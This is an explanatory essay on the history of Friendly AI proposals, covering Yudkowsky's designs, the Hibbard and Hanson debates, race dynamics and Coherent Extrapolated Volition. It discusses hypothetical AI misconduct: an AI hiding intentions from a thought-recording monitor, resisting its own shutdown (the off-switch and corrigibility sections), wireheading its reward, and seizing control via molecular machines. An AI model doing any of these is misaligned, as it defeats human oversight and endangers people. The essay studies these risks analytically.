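In the less demanding version, the AI would help build a system that wrote readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to a record the AI could not alter. If the AI ever decided to hide something, the decision would appear in the record before it could act. Yudkowsky noted that this works only if the intention shows up at the level being recorded, a human can recognise it, and the AI hasn't already found a way round the system. The AI must also be Friendly while it helps build the system, so the system protects against later failures but not against a design that was wrong from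 the beginning.

### Hibbard's criticism of the Guidelines

The institute also published the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, a set of recommendations for AI developers, with *Creating Friendly AI* as background. Bill Hibbard, who developed open-source scientific visualisation software at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) to SL4 and another mailing list on 9 May 2003. His first complaint was that the institute ignored politics. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" owned by corporations and governments, which would give the AIs goals such as profit and military power. He thought only a public movement could prevent this, by pushing governments to regulate AI and set up an agency to monitor its development. He has been right so far about ownership, as the leading AI models now belong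 to large companies.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that the main danger was people destroying the world by accident. He argued that "there is nothing to fight over," because anyone who could reliably give an AI some set of values could also give it a fair set, and anyone who couldn't would be committing suicide by trying. He also rejected Hibbard's picture of AI, in which everyone's systems improve at about the same rate and a government worker can inspect a design and tell whether it is safe. He said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them, and that it was hopeless to enforce Friendly AI on someone who opposed it.

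This is a reasonable argument that a government can't force a company to build a Friendly AI. It is a weaker argument against regulation, because a law could stop or delay a dangerous project without saying how to build a safe one. The claim that there was nothing to fight over also depended on different teams building the same AI. If competent teams could build AIs with different values, people would have a great deal to fight over. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, thought much of the disagreement was ultimately about how fast the singularity would happen.

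Hibbard's second, stronger objection was that the Guidelines used words such as "valid", "good", "mistaken", and "programmers' intentions" without defining them, so a company could interpret them however it liked. Yudkowsky agreed that they needed definitions and called the document "confessedly incomplete". He said a finished theory would refer only to things that physically exist, the AI's sensory input, and computations the AI can perform. The missing definitions were a large gap because an AI that checks its own origins for mistakes needs a definition of a mistake.

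Hibbard also pointed out that the full definition of Friendliness required the AI to understand most humans well enough to separate what they all share from their individual personalities. Only a superintelligence could do this, so the programmers would choose the AI's values until it became one. Yudkowsky answered that a young AI shouldn't be acting in the real world. If it had to act, it should do what the programmer said, perhaps with the power to veto instructions. He agreed that the theory would be incomplete until it specified how to teach the AI.

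In the fourth objection, Hibbard said that Bayesian reasoning was not enough for intelligence, which also needed sensory experience and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Yudkowsky said that reinforcement learning follows from Bayesian reasoning, and compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard later argued over Hibbard's proposal to train AIs to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to build the result into more powerful AIs as their values. Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In a reply that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard said that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would "certainly not be fooled". He was probably right that it could tell the difference, but if its values came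 from an earlier, cruder classifier, it could know that the pictures weren't happy people and still prefer them.

In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard also argued for publishing AI designs. He wrote that the designers represent all of humanity, whether they like it or not, and that people who act for others need to be open about what they do. A public design would let far more people look for errors. Malicious or incompetent people could use it too, but he thought democratic governments had the resources to reach an intelligence explosion first, since there might be years or even decades between human-level AI and the explosion. This answer would fail if the explosion took hours, as Yudkowsky thought it might. In 2001, however, Yudkowsky still considered scientific openness good and secrecy bad.

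### What he dropped and what came back

Yudkowsky's largest change of mind came in late 2002, and he says it began with a science fiction story he was writing. The story involved a device that forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes without thinking. He compared it with natural selection and human intelligence, and realised that all three narrow the range of outcomes. An AI would steer the future towards whatever its utility function ranked highest. In 2001 he hadn't been sure that a superintelligence could turn everything in its reach into paperclips. He now concluded that his 1997 design would have killed everyone and left generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

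Eliezer Yudkowsky later gave up the plan for the institute to start coding as soon as it had the money. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that he had been comparing himself with rival projects, even though the best project in the world could still get everyone killed. He decided not to go ahead until he knew that doing so was safe, and later asked for mathematical proof. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who solved Friendliness before building an AGI was unlikely to build the first one.

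*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) then replaced the 2001 account of what Friendliness is with a new one. Hibbard acknowledged in his *SIAI CV critique* that this removed the undefined terms, but he still thought it neglected politics.

The idea of an AI that doubts its own goals returned in later research on "corrigible" AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot that is unsure what its user wants. If the user reaches for the off switch, the robot can infer that its plan is probably bad, so it has a reason to let the user switch it off. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain of what the user wants, or if the user often makes mistakes. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong had studied a similar problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They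 looked for a utility function that would give an AI no reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown, but none they examined met all their requirements.

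## The argument for building Friendly AI before anyone else builds AI

Legg objected that a team that solved Friendliness before building an AGI would probably not be the first to build one. This objection mattered if, as Yudkowsky thought, nobody would get the chance to build a second. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he wrote that the institute had to find the money and the people, solve the technical problems and start the AI, "all before anyone else throws something together that only does recursive self-improvement".

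That paper gives the reasons only in passing. The fullest account is by Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted for a book that Oxford University Press published in 2008. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave a short version for newcomers. None of the three texts sets the argument out as a list, but together they come to this:

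1. People can build an AGI without understanding how it works.
2. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so the skill needed to build an AGI keeps falling.
3. Making an AGI Friendly takes understanding, which computing power does not supply.
4. The first AI that can keep improving itself gains a lead that no later AI can overcome.
5. Nobody can enforce a ban on building AI.
6. Therefore a careful team must finish a Friendly AI before anyone else builds a self-improving one.

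### Building a mind without understanding it

Natural selection produced human intelligence by keeping chance mutations that happened to work. Yudkowsky feared that programmers would do something similar, piling up useful algorithms until the combination was intelligent. They would not understand in any depth how it worked, but would still expect it to be friendly. He compared them to alchemists. A civil engineer can promise that a bridge will carry 30-ton vehicles because she has chosen a design whose strength she can calculate, whereas an alchemist followed a recipe and hoped it would work. Yudkowsky thought the danger came from programmers who wrongly believed they could make an AI friendly, since programmers who recognized their ignorance could leave it switched off.

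Faster computers make this kind of blind building easier. Suppose a program tries 1,000 designs a day and only one design in a billion is any good. It would need about 2,700 years to try a billion designs, but less than three on a computer a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He expected computers to keep getting faster under Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

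The same search doesn't produce a Friendly AI, because the search needs a test to tell good designs from bad ones. Programmers can test whether an AI solves puzzles, but not how it will treat people once it is more powerful than they are, because by then it is too late to change it. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army training a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network passed every test on the researchers' photographs and then failed at the Pentagon. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. He warned that he could not find a first-hand report and that the story might be apocryphal, but the mistake is common in machine learning.

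In the 2004 paper he called the people he was worried about "meddling dabblers". If one of them did build an AI, he expected it to kill everyone rather than trap humanity in a world run on a bad moral theory, because anyone careless enough to pick a foolish goal would probably get the engineering wrong too. He thought any particular dabbler was unlikely to succeed, "but there's a plentiful supply of dabblers, and Moore's Law keeps lowering the bar".

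In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight and that Moore's Law would not solve. This fits awkwardly with the previous claim, though both can be true if better hardware makes AI easier to build only slowly. In that case, the most likely rival is a strong research group with new ideas, and dabblers matter much less. A strong group would be harder to beat, but there would be fewer such groups, and the institute could at least find and talk to them.

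### Why the first AI would win

The fourth premise, which Yudkowsky called a first-mover effect, is that the future depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold, such as being able to keep improving itself. His example was humans, who ended up with all the technology even though chimpanzees, their close relatives, were only slightly behind by the standards of evolution.

To show how a small difference could be decisive, he described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. The physicists stacked layers of uranium and graphite, and each layer slightly increased the amount of fission a neutron set off. Fermi correctly calculated that the reaction would begin to sustain itself between the 56th and 57th layers. The pile's behaviour changed suddenly at that point, even though the team had been adding material gradually.

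Yudkowsky applied this to an AI in which each improvement leads to others. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 more on average, the chain dies out after about 1,670 improvements. If it leads to 1.0006, the chain can grow without limit. A rival only slightly behind could therefore still be below the threshold of 1 when the leader was already far above it.

Fermi could name the layer in advance because he had measured how neutrons multiply in uranium. Nobody had made a comparable measurement for programs that improve programs, so the reactor shows that sudden changes happen in nature, but not whether AI is one of them. The 2010 paper acknowledged that an AI might use up the easy improvements first and slow down. It still predicted fast progress because of hardware. If software is what holds AI back, then by the time somebody writes the right program, the world may have a glut of computers ready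 to run many fast copies of it.

Even an AI that thinks very fast needs some way to act on the world. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns to predict how proteins fold, has laboratories make some to order, and uses them to build the first molecular machines. He estimated that this would take about a week and said that an AI would probably find a better way. But thinking a million times faster doesn't speed up a laboratory's chemistry. If the first ten designs failed and each took three days to make and ship, the AI would lose a month. To avoid this, it would have to predict the chemistry almost perfectly from the start.

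He admitted that he had no precise calculation, but said that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely and that planning for them was safer. If the jump never came, the institute could switch to helping most AI developers make their systems Friendly, and its technical work would still be useful. A plan that relied on slow growth would fail completely if the jump came. But preparing for a jump would also make the switch harder, because a small team that had spent ten years working apart from the rest of the field would have few friends there when it needed to persuade everyone else.

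### Why not stop everyone?

Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one determined group, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy needs everyone. If a single self-improving AI can end the world, a ban on building one has to be unanimous. He thought raising $100 million would be hard, but vastly easier than achieving a global political change.

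He also thought that AI would be much harder to police than nuclear weapons. Governments can guard plutonium and enriched uranium, but the raw material for AI was already in wristwatches and dishwashers, and people lacked only the knowledge to build it. He wouldn't have relied on limits on supercomputers, but he wouldn't have fought them hard either, because he didn't expect the careful team to need supercomputers. The 2010 paper added that countries and companies would have too much to gain from AI for a restrictive treaty to hold.

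Yudkowsky argued that building AIs that stop at a safe level of intelligence would not help unless those AIs could stop other people from building an unlimited one. Otherwise, he argued, someone would eventually build one, just as the ace of clubs eventually turns up when you keep dealing cards from a deck. He also considered waiting for biologists or brain scanning to produce smarter humans, who could then take on the problem. He said he would be pleasantly surprised if this worked, but he expected it to take too long.

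It is hard to tell from history whether governments would hold back from a dangerous technology. The obvious case is the atomic bomb. Manhattan Project physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely improbable, so leaders never had to choose between the bomb and a serious risk of global catastrophe. Shulman (2011) found relatively little evidence in the historical record about whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid such a risk. That is also a reason not to be confident that they would.

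Yudkowsky has since changed his mind about the race. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that everyone dies no matter who wins, and that stopping is possible and might not be very hard.

### How much does time matter?

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the institute felt it had to hurry. Suppose thirty groups are trying to build an AGI without making it Friendly, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in any given year. Together they have about a 3% chance per year. If a team building a Friendly AI needs 20 years, its chance of finishing first is 0.97^20, or about 54%. If it needs 10 years, the chance is 0.97^10, or about 74%. If nobody builds a Friendly AI, the chance of a century passing without an unfriendly one is about 5%.

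The result depends on the yearly risk as well as on the team's speed:

| Others' chance per year | Careful team needs 10 years | Careful team needs 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% |
| 3% | 74% | 54% |
| 6% | 54% | 29% |

For a 20-year project, cutting the yearly risk from 3% to 1% helps more than halving the project's length. A treaty could reduce the risk by that much even if several countries ignored it. Restrictions could therefore be useful even if nobody can enforce a complete ban, and an institute that wanted more time had a reason to support them.

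The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same every year, although the argument about cheaper computing implies that it rises. If the risk is 3% a year for the first ten years and 6% a year for the next ten, the 20-year team's chance falls from 54% to about 40%. The calculation further assumes that the careful team's research never helps its rivals, an assumption the institute later doubted.

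The largest assumption is that the careful team's AI will be Friendly. Suppose a team that takes 20 years has an 80% chance of getting the design right, while a team that rushes and finishes in 10 has a 50% chance. The slow team wins the race 54% of the time, so it builds a Friendly AI about 43% of the time (0.54 × 0.8). The fast team wins 74% of the time but builds a Friendly AI only 37% of the time (0.74 × 0.5). It would need to get the design right at least 59% of the time to justify the rush. The institute could not estimate any of these numbers, and the argument for going first gives no way to tell whether a team of its size had a 50% or a 0.1% chance of getting the design right.

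### The debate with Robin Hanson

Robin Hanson had worked in AI research before he became an economist. He expected machines to transform the economy, perhaps very quickly, but he doubted that one machine in one building would take over from everybody else. His 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), took place on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they both wrote for. ("Foom" stands for a sudden takeoff.)

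Hanson asked his readers to imagine themselves as investors considering a company called UberTool, which claims to have found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. The company plans to sell almost nothing and use the tools to make better tools until it is ready to burst out and take over the world. Hanson thought a sensible investor would turn it down. He counted at most three times in history when tools that improve other tools had changed the growth rate of the whole world economy.

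He also gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would make his own team better at building computer tools. The team invented the mouse and did early work on hypertext, and both eventually spread around the world. But Engelbart's laboratory did not become dominant, and other organisations made most of the money.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse makes it easier to edit a document, but the inventing still happens in a human brain, which the mouse doesn't improve. If an inventor spends 10% of his time editing, even a tool that made editing instant would raise his output by only about 11%. An AI that rewrites itself improves the part that does the inventing. This argument explains why Engelbart failed to take off, but it doesn't show that an AI would take off.

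Their deeper disagreement was about what intelligence is made of. Hanson thought it was mostly a large stock of knowledge and skills. He pointed to Lenat, who had turned from Eurisko to Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts, because he thought lack of knowledge was holding programs back. If Hanson was right, progress would come from many small additions by many firms, which would buy, copy and steal one another's work.

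Suppose a hundred firms each find ten improvements a year and half of these reach everyone else. Each firm then gains 505 improvements a year, its own ten plus 495 from the others. An equally good team that cut itself off would gain only its own ten. In practice, a secretive team could still copy whatever its rivals published, but it would have little to trade for the improvements they kept private.

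Yudkowsky thought a mind's design mattered far more than how much it knew. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, so a fairly small change in design seems to have made an enormous difference. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could swap pieces of their minds. If they couldn't, each improvement would stay inside the AI that found it, and the leading AI could increase its lead.

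The comparison with chimpanzees supports both sides. It shows that a modest change to a brain can have huge effects. But people with modern brains lived as hunters for tens of thousands of years, and they eventually built rockets by passing on what they learned, which is closer to Hanson's picture of progress.

Hanson also asked why anyone should trust the winning team. He distinguished a friendly product, which does what its makers want, from a friendly project, whose makers want what is good for everyone else. Yudkowsky had written mostly about the product. Hanson warned that treating a new technology as a total war, in which one side wins everything, makes others afraid and more likely to fight. A team that announced plans to build the last important machine would give others a reason to stop it.

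Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't asking one group to defeat the others, because a Friendly AI would act for humanity as a whole and not for its programmers. He also said that an intelligence explosion wouldn't be slower just because a fast one would have frightening political consequences. He was right about that, but it leaves Hanson's question of trust open. People outside the team would have had to take its intentions on faith and also believe that it could turn them into code.

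Neither man persuaded the other. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky relied on ideas he had made up for this one argument, while economists had tested theirs on centuries of growth. Yudkowsky objected that the human brain had hardly changed during those centuries, so the data couldn't show what happens when the brain itself gets better. In 2008 neither side had written down how much extra intelligence it expected from each investment or said which past events would prove it wrong, and in 2013 Yudkowsky suggested that both do so as a way forward.

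So far, several large companies have built AI systems of roughly similar ability, and ideas and staff have moved between them, much as Hanson expected. The leading systems have also needed enormous amounts of money and hardware, which counts against the theory that a dabbler could build AI. But no AI has yet redesigned itself without people, so the main prediction remains untested.

### What racing does to safety

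If several teams believe that the first AI will decide everything, each has a reason to cut corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. The teams also feel some degree of enmity, from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's safe victory is as bad for them as a disaster).

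In the model, extra teams and extra enmity can both make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about the teams' skill can also make it more likely. If every team knows every other team's skill, the leading team chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity is 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%. If it were any more careful, the team behind would have reason to reduce its own safety and overtake.

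In this model, a well-meaning team that joins the race can make things worse, because the others respond by taking less care. Yudkowsky could object that any team in the model can make its AI safer by slowing down, whereas he thought most teams would not know how to make an AI Friendly at any speed. For such teams, slowing down would help only if they learned how in the extra time or let someone else finish first.

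## Coherent extrapolated volition, 2004: what the AI was meant to do

A careful team that built the first seed AI would still have to decide what the AI should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), published in May 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, and then act on those wishes where they agree.

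Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into three problems. The first was to keep a goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself, which he then considered fairly straightforward in theory. The second, harder problem was to choose a good goal, and this is the only one CEV addresses. The hardest was to find any form of goal that an AI could pursue without wiping out humanity by default. For example, an AI whose goal is to have people press its reward button might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward.

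Yudkowsky compared arguing about this choice to planning the victory party before winning the revolution. He expected people to enjoy the argument too much, so he asked them to donate to the institute before speculating on the SL4 mailing list about what CEV would produce, though they could point out problems for free. A $10 donation allowed someone to argue for 48 hours, $200 for a year, and $1,000 until the singularity.

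The choice still mattered, because a team could solve everything else and then fail at this step. Yudkowsky rejected the usual idea of giving the AI a short list of moral principles. Humans have hundreds of drives, and an AI given only ten of them would ignore the rest. It might, for example, keep everyone safe by taking away their freedom. A list would also preserve its writers' moral mistakes.

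### Decisions and volitions

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, in this case box B.

Other volitions are further from what the person thinks now. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred of Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his decision if he hated less. Yudkowsky concluded that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

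He didn't want people to treat one another this way. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, the friend's decision should stand, because humans are bad at guessing each other's deeper wishes and too fond of interfering. He thought a superintelligence needed different rules because it could grant far more dangerous wishes than a friend could, and granting a fatal wish to someone who didn't understand it would be little better than shooting them.

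Yudkowsky's definition of CEV has eight clauses. The first four describe how to extrapolate people's wishes, and the rest say which results to use:

| Clause | What the AI has to work out |
|---|---|
| Knew more | What people would choose if they had the facts, as when Fred learns where the diamond is |
| Thought faster | What they would choose after more thought, such as a simpler way to reach a banana |
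| Were more the people we wished we were | Which of their own desires they would change, such as Fred's hatred |
| Had grown up farther together | How they would develop by influencing one another, rather than alone |
| The extrapolation converges | Whether a person's or a society's possible futures lead to the same wish; if not, the AI leaves the options open |
| Our wishes cohere | Whether different people's wishes add up or cancel out |
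| Extrapolated as we wish | Which desires people would want the AI to take into account |
| Interpreted as we wish | Whether people would want to rewrite or replace the whole procedure |

In *Collective Volition*, an SL4 post that uses the proposal's earlier name, Yudkowsky (2004) explained that the AI should approximate what extrapolated humankind would decide, rather than serve these wishes from the outside. An AI whose only goal was to satisfy people could rewire them, as in the 2001 dialogues.

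Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, as when there is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow and the AI can't narrow this down. Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, Fred wouldn't want the banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to Fred as he is now. He would agree at once with a short-distance wish, would need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance one, and couldn't make sense of a long-distance one.

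### Why it isn't a majority vote

In CEV, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity can outweigh a weak, muddled opposing wish held by 60%. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but suppose each person's wish counts for its strength on a scale from 0 to 10, or half that if it is muddled. In a population of 100, sixty people with a muddled wish of strength 2 contribute 60 × 2 × 0.5 = 60. Ten people with a clear opposing wish of strength 9 contribute 10 × 9 = 90, so their wish prevails.

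He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this was a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake today, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes. If the AI needed a margin of 20 to prevent something and 100 to bring it about, the ten people in the example could block a plan but not impose one.

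This protects minorities, but it requires a way to compare the strength of different people's wishes. Without one, fanatics might gain influence simply by caring more. Yudkowsky expected knowledge and reflection to weaken many fanatical wishes, but some fanatics might have thought carefully about what they want.

### A procedure that can replace itself

CEV was only an initial dynamic, the procedure the programmers would start the AI with. Once the AI had a good enough idea of what humanity wants, it would work out what code humanity would want it to run. That might be a better version of CEV, a constitution, or no AI at all. The first version would not need to be perfect, but it would have to be good enough to work this out.

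Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused the starting procedure with a design for a pleasant world, and that his rules about agreement suited the latter better. If every change needed broad compromise, humanity might never get beyond the programmers' first attempt. He left the rules in the text but wrote that they belonged in the starting procedure only if they didn't get in the way of improving it. He also kept the CEV proposal itself, although he said he might scrap it in 2005. An older wiki page on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, wrongly takes his change of mind about the rules to mean that he considered CEV obsolete.

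Yudkowsky began with humanity as a whole, rather than giving each person their own wish, because the procedure could be replaced. A collective procedure can decide to give everyone a private world, but people in separate private worlds could not redesign the whole system together, so any mistake in the rules between them would be permanent. An individual procedure would also have to decide immediately what to do with a six-month-old baby, whose mind contains no wish to grow into an adult human.

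### When the AI should stop

If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely. The young AI should leave the problem unsolved and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess. The programmers could then try another reasonable definition of what humanity wants, but they must not keep trying until they found a result they liked. He suggested a limit of about three tries, which would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), compared with four bits for sixteen tries.

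CEV might also run as designed and still produce something terrible. To guard against this, the programmers could appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded, to approve or reject the predicted outcome. Yudkowsky did not allow the judge to ask for changes.

The judge's job would be very hard, because even a good future would contain things that horrify people today. An American from 1800 might have been appalled by the America of 2000, including some of its moral progress. The judge would have to tell changes that only seem horrifying from real disasters. Yudkowsky wasn't sure whether a finished theory would need a judge or provide a better test.

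### Who gave the programmers the right?

CEV helped the institute's strategy mainly by answering the obvious political objection that a few programmers shouldn't decide the future of humanity. Yudkowsky agreed that they shouldn't, calling them "ordinary shmucks" whose wishes deserved no more weight than anyone else's. Under CEV, the programmers would choose the procedure, but everyone's wishes would determine the result. They could refuse to run it, but they had no right to adjust the outcome.

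He defended this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are technically brilliant and afraid of making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew building the same machine. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless because he would refuse. They need advice that he would also want them to follow, such as to not trust their present beliefs, extrapolate what they would want if they knew more, and include everyone in the world.

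In 2003 Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that there was nothing to fight over. In 2004 he set aside all projects that wanted to take over the world or had no doubts about their own morality, and asked whether the others would still have anything to fight over. He answered, "I honestly don't know." He thought they could agree not to care as long as none of them knew.

This kind of agreement depends on nobody knowing the result. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped start, compares the two sides to scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Both can accept an AI that works out the answer from evidence, because each expects to be right. But if the al-Qaeda programmers came to believe better-informed people would abandon Islam, they would have a reason to leave the agreement and build their own AI.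 Yudkowsky saw a similar danger in letting the programmers look at the outcome before starting the machine.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) interprets the story as one where both sides discover that they share a single extrapolated volition, and it doesn't find this idea of a hidden common goal very useful. That interpretation goes further than the story, in which the two sides agree only on a procedure and still expect different results. But if they share too little, the procedure will disappoint at least one of them.

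Under CEV, powerful people would also have to give up almost everything they might win. There were about six billion people in 2004, so a project with 100 members would have had one sixty-millionth of the total weight. A selfish project with a 1% chance of winning the race might well prefer to take that chance. An unsigned commenter on the Arbital page similarly objects that equal weights greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which the commenter considers a strange way to prevent conflict. The commenter accepts that enormous wealth could satisfy people who only want happy, normal lives, but not those who care about what the rest of the world is like.

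A selfish project isn't a careful one, as Yudkowsky could answer, but this means that CEV prevents fighting only among people who have already agreed not to impose their own values. They would also have to trust one another, because a rival government couldn't easily check whether the institute was running CEV or a version that favoured its donors.

Even honest programmers would influence the result. Yudkowsky admitted that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, and that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". He was content with this as long as each version led somewhere good, but two projects that expected different good futures might not accept it.

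### Would people's wishes agree?

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect more agreement than we see today. People often disagree because they have the facts wrong or haven't thought a problem through, and CEV would correct both. He also argued that hatred tends to cancel out while goodwill adds up. If two peoples hate each other, their wishes conflict, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everyone well, so their wishes reinforced each other. This could give kind people a large influence, but it doesn't show that knowledge will remove most disagreements, since two people who know everything about a farm can still disagree about how much the animals' pain matters.

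He didn't need complete agreement, however. In a quotation on LessWrong, he explains that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of an extrapolated volition that are coherent. If almost everyone wants to stay alive but people disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect their lives and not act on the toppings. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) makes the same point and compares the process to "reflective equilibrium", the philosopher John Rawls's term for the result of adjusting our principles and our judgments about particular cases until they fit together.

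Recent critics reject the idea that there is a single underlying answer to find. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects that CEV treats disagreements as errors for idealisation to filter out. *Positive Alignment* (2026) shares the aim of helping people flourish but doesn't assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. It addresses a world in which many people and organisations pursue different goals. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that what people want from an AI can change over time, so there may be no fixed target.

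CEV can cope with some of this, because it leaves real disagreements alone and can replace its own rules. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a harder objection. It argues that appealing to people's preferences about how to settle a conflict doesn't avoid the problem, because those preferences are also values, and people disagree about them too. The programmers must still decide how far to extrapolate and how much agreement is enough before humanity can vote on either question.

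Leaving disagreements alone also has the drawback that the AI does less when people agree less. If people agreed only that they didn't want to die, CEV would prevent extinction and do little else. Yudkowsky thought humanity might want a limited result like that, which he called "emergency first aid".

### Whose wishes count?

CEV gives every living human equal weight. According to Arbital, the AI shouldn't start by including all mammals, because this could make a mistake permanent and extrapolated animals might want terrible things. If humans would decide on reflection to include chimpanzees, the AI can add them later.

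But the programmers could use the same argument to count only themselves and rely on their better selves to include everyone else. Arbital's answer is mostly political. Unlike animals and the dead, other people can object and withdraw their support. This is a practical reason to draw the line there but a weak moral one, because it ties people's claims to the trouble they could cause. Small children and uncontacted tribes can't cause any, and the page includes them partly because leaving out powerless people would be unfair.

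Yudkowsky considered the possibility that most people would be selfish even after extrapolation. In his example, 80% of humanity might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He called this a real possibility but refused to add a bill of rights to the initial dynamic. He expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong, and he thought that imposing them would amount to taking over the world.

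As a safeguard, Arbital suggests that the AI also extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors and let them accept or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wills that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors rejected that too, the AI would shut down. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives a small group a veto, the kind of privilege Yudkowsky designed CEV to avoid.

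A much smaller group could cause trouble if the AI settled disagreements by bargaining. Arbital had suggested that minorities could protect what they cared about most in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of a "parliament". If the bargaining failed, a randomly chosen participant would become dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that if 1% of people truly wanted to create a hell for everyone else, there would be a 1% chance that the dictator was one of them.

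Suppose a good future is worth 1 to the other 99%, getting nothing is worth 0, and the hell is worth −100. Without a deal, their expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do slightly better by giving the 1% all the resources in return for being left alone, which is worth 0. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection. He said that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

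### Goertzel's alternative

In his 2010 blog post *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Ben Goertzel changed the example of Fred from murder to marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie because she reminds him of his mother, and a wiser Fred would be disgusted by this. Yudkowsky's reasoning implies that Fred's volition does not include marrying her. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of a machine that decided such things for him. He thought that working through our own illusions is part of being human. Yudkowsky's rules would probably stop the AI from interfering in Fred's marriage, since humanity has no strong shared wish about it, but they wouldn't make the AI's judgment of Fred any more reliable.

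Goertzel proposed starting from what people already want and believe. The AI would look for a set of goals and beliefs that was logically consistent, simple, supported by evidence and as close as possible to the sets people already have. Programmers could test a small version straight away on simple software agents. He worried that CEV's repeated reflection might end up far from anything people now value. He had seen something similar in a reasoning program that repaired inconsistent beliefs one at a time. It sometimes ended up very far from where it started, even though a consistent set was close by.

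Goertzel's method still left many choices open, including how to take an average. Suppose three people want 0, 0 and 9 units of something. The ordinary average is 3, but squaring the numbers, averaging them and taking the square root gives 5.2. Goertzel expected people to argue over such settings, and he suspected that CEV would have just as many if anyone defined it precisely. He considered this flexibility an advantage, but it is a problem for Yudkowsky's hope that careful projects would have nothing to fight over.

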